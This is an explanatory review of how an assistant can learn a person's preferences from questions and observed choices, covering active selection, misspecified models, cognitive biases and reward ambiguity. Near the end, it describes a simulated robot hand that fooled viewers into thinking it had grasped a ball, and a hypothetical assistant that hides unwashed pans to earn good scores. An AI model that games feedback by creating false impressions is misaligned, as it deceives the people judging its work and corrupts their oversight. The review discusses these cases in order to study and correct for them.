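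In simulations with a robot arm, Merker and colleagues tested their method on 20 combinations of scenes and neglected features. It improved the reward of the robot's chosen movements by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. The largest improvement, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene where the simulated person neglected both the distance to a bystander and the direction a utensil pointed. As in the study by Ellis and colleagues, these gains are over another active method.

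The robot can also say which feature it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on it. In a study with 12 participants, the corrected starting beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot had learned after ten questions, and using both helped more. But the researchers told the participants which objectives to follow and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. Ruth's assistant would have to work out both for itself.

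Focusing on one feature can become a disadvantage. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the robot that gave explanations improved at first and then got worse. If Ruth thinks only about noise, her answers don't show how much water she would waste for a quiet evening. Some participants also disliked having to ignore the other objectives.

### How much random questions already achieve

The fairest test of active choice compares it with random questions given to the same learner. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) makes this comparison for reward functions represented by neural networks. Computing a question's information gain requires sampling many plausible reward functions, which is difficult when each is a network with thousands of weights.

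PreferenceEKF reduces the problem to 200 dimensions. The learner first trains one network on eight comparisons and records how its weights change. It then finds the main directions of change and represents its uncertainty along them as a bell-shaped distribution. After each answer, the learner updates this distribution with the extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking method. It then draws 100 networks from the distribution and uses them to calculate the information gain of possible questions.

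Zhou and Biyik compared this method with four others on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and navigating mazes. Each learner asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000, and roughly 5 to 15% of the simulated answers were wrong. The table shows how much better each method predicted new answers over the whole run when it chose questions by information gain instead of at random. The p-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large if active choice made no difference.

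| How the learner represents its uncertainty | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 200-dimensional subspace (PreferenceEKF) | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| One network with random parts switched off (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Bell-shaped approximation around one network (Laplace) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the network's last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

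Choosing questions actively clearly helped three of the five methods, but not dropout, and the evidence that it helped PreferenceEKF is weak. Zhou and Biyik say in an appendix that all five did better with active questions, but these tests don't support that claim for all five.

In some cases, the learning method mattered more than the choice of questions. With active questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the five separate networks. Its score fell by only 0.01 on average when its questions were random, so it still did better than the five networks did with active questions. A method that learns more from each answer may benefit less from choosing its questions. When Zhou and Biyik selected questions by the uncertainty of the answer or by disagreement among the sampled networks, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random questions.

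When Zhou and Biyik used the learned reward functions to train policies, all the methods produced policies of similar quality, so better predictions did not lead to clearly better behaviour either.

Earlier research found similarly uneven benefits. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019) describes a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which a system learned tasks such as simple video games from human comparisons. Choosing the comparisons the system was most uncertain about helped in some tasks, made no significant difference in others and sometimes made performance worse. A 2018 follow-up study did not use active selection.

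Clarke tested several explanations and concluded that the benefit of well-chosen questions depends on two properties of the task. One is how many comparisons the learner needs for a good reward function. If a few random ones are enough, choosing them carefully cannot save many answers. The other is how often the system generates behaviour that is informative to ask about.

If informative questions are rare, most randomly chosen questions are wasted, just as most observations are in passive watching. But no selection rule can help if the system hasn't yet generated any informative behaviour, as when a robot has only ever fallen over and so has no examples of walking for a person to compare.

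### Comparing clips that end in the same state

A learner can know in advance why some questions are better than others. Suppose the assistant shows Ruth two short recordings of an evening, one ending with an empty sink and the other with a full one. She may prefer the first because of what happens in it or because she is thinking about tomorrow's washing-up, and the assistant can't tell which from her choice alone.

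Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model this by adding the future that the person expects, V, to the rewards in each clip. She then picks the first clip with probability

σ(Σr − Σr′ + V(s) − V(s′)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the sums are the rewards in the two clips, and s and s′ are the states in which they end. If both clips end in the same state, the two V terms cancel, and her answer depends only on the rewards in the clips.

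For example, the assistant may want to know whether the rewards in the first clip are 1 higher or 1 lower than in the second. If the first clip also ends in a state that Ruth values 8 more, she picks it 99.99% of the time when its rewards are higher and 99.91% when they are lower, so her answer is almost useless. If the clips end in the same state, the probabilities are 73% and 27%.

Marklund and Van Roy simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 5 × 5 grid. When the two clips being compared ended in different states, the learner needed about 15,000 random comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had only 50 numbers to estimate, a reward and an expected future reward for each of the 25 squares. But only the corner square had a reward, so in many pairs both clips contained the same rewards.

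Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same state, especially when the simulated person cared a lot about the future. The learner doesn't need to adapt its questions to earlier answers to get this benefit, so the questions could be written beforehand. However, pairs of clips with a common ending may be hard to find among recordings of ordinary life.

### Comparisons of text

Developers of language models also use comparisons. They show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better, then use the answers either to train a reward model or to adjust the language model directly. In both cases, active selection means choosing which prompts and pairs of replies to show.

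Ellis and colleagues also tested their rule on Reddit comments. The learner asked about comments from a veterinary advice forum and then judged comments from a philosophy forum. The rule again did better than information gain. This kind of transfer could be useful because it is easier to find people who can compare simple texts than people who can compare specialist ones. However, the answers came from 50 randomly generated reward functions that scored comments on features such as readability and sentiment. Real readers also care whether a comment is true, which these features don't measure.

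Information gain is harder to apply to a large language model, because the learner needs several plausible reward models to distinguish its own uncertainty from noise in people's answers. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their subspace method would work for reward models of that size. With direct training, a single language model can supply a probability for each answer, but this gives only the first term of the information gain. Choosing the pairs with probabilities closest to 50–50 would then favour pairs the model has not learned to rank, but also pairs whose replies are equally good.

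Developers may also want to send out many questions at once instead of waiting for each answer. If the learner picks the thousand questions with the highest scores, many may be nearly the same. The first few answers would then make the remaining questions less useful, but people would already be working on them. Clarke lists large batches as one possible reason for active selection to fail.

Zhou and Biyik repeated their robotics comparison with real answers from a crowd, and active selection did not beat random selection for any of the five methods. They suggest that this was because the people had different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. The experiment used recorded movements rather than text, but training data for language models can also combine answers from people with different preferences. So far, these studies support active selection more strongly when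 the answers come from one simulated person than when they come from a real crowd.

### The cost of an answer

Needing fewer answers does not always save time. If Ruth takes 15 seconds to answer each question, and active choice reduces the number of questions from 80 to 60, she saves five minutes. But if she also has to wait five seconds while the assistant chooses each question, both approaches take 20 minutes.

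The waiting time depends heavily on the method. The most expensive questions in the experiments by Mindermann and colleagues took a few seconds each to compute on one graphics processor. For PreferenceEKF, active choice increased the average running time from 9.9 to 12.1 minutes. For the method that samples the last layer, the increase was from 572 to 780 minutes. Computers can do some of this work while the person is away, but not when the person is waiting for a question that depends on their previous answer.

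Some questions also take more effort to answer than others. A question that provides 0.6 bits in 10 seconds gives 3.6 bits per minute, while one that provides 0.8 bits in 30 seconds gives only 1.6. A learner that maximizes information per question would choose the second, even though the first makes better use of Ruth's time.

Explanations may make the questions easier. Participants in a study by Merker and colleagues found questions easier to answer when the robot explained what it was unsure about, and reported a lower workload. Correcting the starting beliefs improved what the robot learned but did not change the workload.

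Merker and colleagues also compared these participants with another group of 12, who had taught a robot by moving its arm. Answering questions was much less physically demanding (3.8 compared with 31.7 on a standard workload scale). Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for the demonstrations, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Excluding physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7, so the mental effort may have been about the same.

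## What goes wrong when the model of the person is mistaken?

Suppose Ruth dislikes the dishwasher's noise whenever she is home. None of the assistant's three candidates fits her. "Quiet" covers only the evening, "thrifty" is about half-empty machines, and "tidy" would have the machine run as soon as possible.

Estimates of how many observations a learner needs usually assume that the true reward function is among the candidates it considers. They also assume that the learner knows how the person's rewards lead to her actions. If either assumption is wrong, more observations can make the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

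### When the true reward function is not on the list

Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, so if they are all wrong, a passive learner's posterior still tends to settle on one of them. It settles on the candidate whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's actual choices, averaged over the situations the learner observes. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) cites this standard result, which dates from 1966.

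Here is what each candidate predicts, and what Ruth really prefers when she is at home:

| Situation | Tidy | Quiet | Thrifty | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full at ten at night | Start | Wait | Start | Wait |
| Half full at noon | Start | Start | Wait | Wait |
| Half full at ten at night | Start | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Full at noon | Start | Start | Start | Wait |

Suppose Ruth does what she prefers 90% of the time. If the assistant sees nine full machines at 10 p.m. for every half-full one at noon, the evidence favours "quiet" over "thrifty" by about 2 bits per observation. After ten observations, the odds for "quiet" are typically about a million to one. "Quiet" is still wrong, but it correctly predicts Ruth's preference in nine out of ten of these cases.

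An active learner can end up with a worse candidate. Say the assistant starts with probabilities of 7% for "tidy", 42% for "quiet" and 51% for "thrifty", and always asks the question with the highest information gain. It asks about the half-full dishwasher at noon, and Ruth says she would wait. It keeps asking this question because it remains the most informative, separating "thrifty" from both other candidates. After three identical answers, "thrifty" has a probability of 99.9%. The assistant now starts a full dishwasher at ten every night, which Ruth dislikes, and it never asks her about that as long as she keeps giving the same answer to the noon question.

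Seeing Ruth wait three times in a row when the machine is full at noon would reveal the problem, because every candidate gives that a probability of only 0.1%. But since all the candidates make the same prediction, asking what she would do there has an information gain of zero, and the active learner has no reason to ask. To notice the problem, the assistant has to check how well its best candidate predicts Ruth's choices, as well as how it compares with the others.

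### Does active selection make the error worse?

Sloman and colleagues tested this with simulated people who accepted or rejected gambles, each with a possible gain and a possible loss. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people chose this way, actively chosen questions led to accurate predictions faster than random questions did.

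The researchers then simulated people who followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better and allows people to distort probabilities. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, actively chosen questions now led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. The learner used its wrong model both to choose the questions and to interpret the answers.

They found the same problem when a learner fitted a straight line to data from a curve. The most informative points for a straight line are at the ends of the range, and a line fitted to the ends misses the middle of the curve. These points don't depend on earlier answers, so a list of questions written in advance does the same harm. The harm comes from asking unrepresentative questions, whether or not the learner adapts them.

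Assuming more noise than there really is can help. Increasing the assumed noise tenfold removed the disadvantage of active selection in the straight-line case, and assuming noisier choices also reduced it for the gambles. However, assuming more noise slows learning. If the assistant assumes that Ruth's answers are 75% reliable instead of 90%, each answer counts for half as many bits, so the assistant needs twice as many answers to reach the same odds.

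Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, prove a bound on the squared prediction error of a learner whose model is wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a term for whether the learner's estimation errors offset the errors of its model, the prediction error is at most

C × (B² + k log(|F|/δ) / n).

Here |F| is the number of candidates, n is the number of observations and k is a constant. B is the largest error that the best candidate makes in any situation. C is the stricter kind of coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of a situation's frequency in use to its frequency in training. More observations shrink the second term but do not change C × B².

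C is infinite for an assistant that asks only about noon. Mixing in some random questions limits C. If a fifth of the questions are about situations drawn at random from Ruth's life, no situation can be more than five times as common in use as in training, so C is at most 5. Sloman and colleagues also recommend more exploratory questions.

Tang and colleagues designed a selection rule that also favours representative situations and those where the two kinds of error should offset each other. It had the lowest error in simulations of fitting a curve, locating sources of sound and timing blood samples. In two of these three tasks, it also chose the least representative situations of all the methods, so being representative is not the only thing that matters. None of the tasks involved learning a reward function.

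### A biased choice can look like a preference

The learner can also go wrong even when the true reward function is on its list. Suppose Ruth is walking to lunch at a vegetarian café, and the shortest way passes a donut shop. She values the café at 10 and the donuts at 6, but she discounts hyperbolically, dividing each value by 1 plus the number of minutes she has to wait for it.

Consider a person who discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of each lunch by one plus the minutes until she gets it. Without discounting, the café is worth 10 to her and the donut shop 6. When she sets out, the café is six minutes away and worth 10/7, or about 1.4, while the donut shop is four minutes away and worth 6/5, or 1.2, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the donut shop on the way, the donuts are worth 6 and the café, two minutes further on, is worth about 3.3, so she goes in.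 A learner that leaves out hyperbolic discounting will take her lunch as evidence that she prefers donuts.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) includes such biases in the learner's model. Some of the people it considers don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, while others do and may take a longer route to avoid it. In one example, a person eats donuts twice and reaches the café once, by the longer route. A learner that models the bias assigns a 59% probability to her preferring the café. A learner that doesn't model it infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise.

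Evans and colleagues showed the same three lunches to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. This shows that many people don't simply count choices, but the margin of error of 7 percentage points is too large to show that most would agree with the model.

Including biases makes the hypothesis space larger. If each of three restaurants has ten possible values, there are 1,000 candidates, or 10 bits. Suppose the learner also considers ten strengths of discounting, ten levels of noise, ten degrees of belief that one restaurant is open, and three types of planner (unbiased, biased and aware of it, or biased and unaware of it). That makes three million candidates, or 21.5 bits. If the new candidates were as easy to tell apart as the old ones, the learner would need only about twice as many observations.

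Different explanations of a person's behaviour are often hard to tell apart. Someone who walks past one donut shop and into another might have given in to temptation, but she might also not have known that the nearer one was open, or might like the second one better. Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such a walk, and their answers included all three explanations. Observing one choice can't show which explanation is right, and neither can observing many choices if the explanations predict the same behaviour each time.

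Ignoring a person's bias can lead to worse reward estimates than modeling it. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people choose noisily but otherwise rationally harmed reward inference far more than the biases did when the learner knew about them. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so she went to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. The learner wrongly concluded that the distant reward was not much better.

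The learner has to know something about the form of a person's mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell show that if it assumes only that her decisions are close to the best ones, it may be unable to identify her preferences even from unlimited observations. If it assumes instead that she ignores some features of a situation, without knowing which, the number of observations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features she might use, provided she relies on only a few of them and some technical conditions hold.

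A mistake about the person's options can be even more harmful. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she values the packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under her true reward function, of the options the robot assumes she had, and the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite reward function.

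Researchers disagree about how accurate the model has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors. But they prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model.

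These results are compatible because one describes what can happen and the other describes what happens under certain conditions. The measure of error also matters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that two reward functions can be very different even when the usual distance between them is small.

### Planners and reward functions

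*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) considers a learner that makes no assumption about how rational the person is. The paper uses the word "planner" for any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner and the reward function together produce the person's behaviour, and the learner sees only that behaviour.

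Suppose Ruth always takes the warmest seat, even after the assistant moves the heater. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: picks what she likes best | She likes warmth |
| Anti-rational: picks what she likes least | She dislikes warmth |
| Indifferent: takes the warmest seat whatever she wants | She values all seats equally |

Moving the heater can show whether Ruth likes warmth or light, but only if the assistant already assumes that she picks what she likes. All three pairs predict the same seat wherever the heater is, so the assistant can't tell them apart by observing her in any set of environments.

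In general, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy, so even complete knowledge of Ruth's behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong add that for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions.

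Preferring simple explanations does not reliably identify the right pair of planner and reward function, even though an indifferent planner that lists every habit looks complicated. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for the right pair can also compute Ruth's policy, and a few more lines can turn that policy into an indifferent planner that always produces it, paired with a reward of zero. The indifferent pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines, so the anti-rational pair is about as complex as the right one.

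If the programs for two pairs differ in length by ten bits, a prior based on simplicity favours the pair with the shorter program by 1,024 to 1. The theorem allows a small difference like this, but doesn't guarantee that it favours the right pair. No observation of Ruth will change these odds, because both pairs predict everything she does equally well.

The result depends on the programming language being "reasonable", since someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the right pair is much more complex than the simplest ones, because describing human biases takes a lot of detail and people disagree about what is rational. Even if the conjecture is false and the right pair is among the simplest, simplicity alone doesn't pick it out.

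The assistant can still predict or imitate Ruth despite this ambiguity. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the assistant tries to get better results for Ruth than she gets herself, because it then has to decide which of her actions are mistakes.

### Assumptions that can resolve the ambiguity

The weak assumption that β is positive rules out the anti-rational explanation. In a single choice, the noisy-choice formula gives the same probabilities for a reward function r with β = 1 as for −r with β = −1. The assumption adds only one bit of information, but observing more choices can't provide it.

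Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions of this kind normative, because they help define what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about what others prefer, so they seem to share many of these assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few of them would let a learner infer the rest from enough data. Requiring β to be positive is not enough by itself, because the assistant still wouldn't know that Ruth gives in to donuts.

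Other evidence could help with that, such as Ruth saying at dinner that she regrets her lunch. But speech is also behaviour, and with a strange enough planner, she could say the opposite of what she feels. The assistant therefore has to assume that she usually means what she says. It can then use her regrets to estimate how strongly temptation affects her, and correct for it on days when she says nothing. It could also watch how she plans when it knows her goal, and assume that she plans the same way at other times.

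*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that the learner model what the person believes. It cites an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. A learner that accounts for this false belief can attribute the feedback to grasping.

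In Lang and Forré's model, a person scores an observation by adding up the features she believes are present, each multiplied by how much she likes it. Suppose Ruth gives a score of 5 when she believes the assistant has washed the pans, and 2 when she believes it has washed some and hidden others in a cupboard. If each feature counts once, washing is worth 5 to her and hiding is worth −3. But if she never suspects that the assistant hides pans, we can't infer from her scores what she thinks of hiding them. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs across all the observations cover every combination of features that can occur.

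Nobody knows exactly which features a person uses. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and its ambiguity disappears. They suggest building such models from large general-purpose AI models, but they haven't tested this. They also assume that the learner knows the person's score for every observation.

### What people say and what they choose

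Ruth's answer to a question about her evening may differ from what she does when the evening comes. Laidlaw and Russell warn that people can struggle to judge a choice described in the abstract, which may bias what a learner infers from their answers. They relate this to the description–experience gap in psychology.

Suppose Ruth says that the dishwasher bothers her after ten o'clock, but in practice she minds it only after 10:20. If her answers are otherwise as reliable as her actions, the earlier formula for her threshold gives a random error of five minutes after about 30 well-chosen questions. But her answers point to ten o'clock, so asking more questions won't remove the 20-minute error. By the same formula, observing about eight real evenings gives a typical error of 20 minutes, and observing more evenings reduces it.

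People's real choices are not always a better guide to their values than what they say. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets smoking. A model may predict perfectly when she will smoke and still be wrong about what she values. But what people say about their values isn't stable. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's answers, and another study in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

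The assistant can measure the gap between Ruth's answers and her actions by asking about evenings it has also observed. If her answers are consistently 20 minutes too early, it can correct them and still benefit from choosing its questions. With smoking, the same comparison would show only that her words and actions differ. The assistant would still have to assume which of them reflects what she wants.
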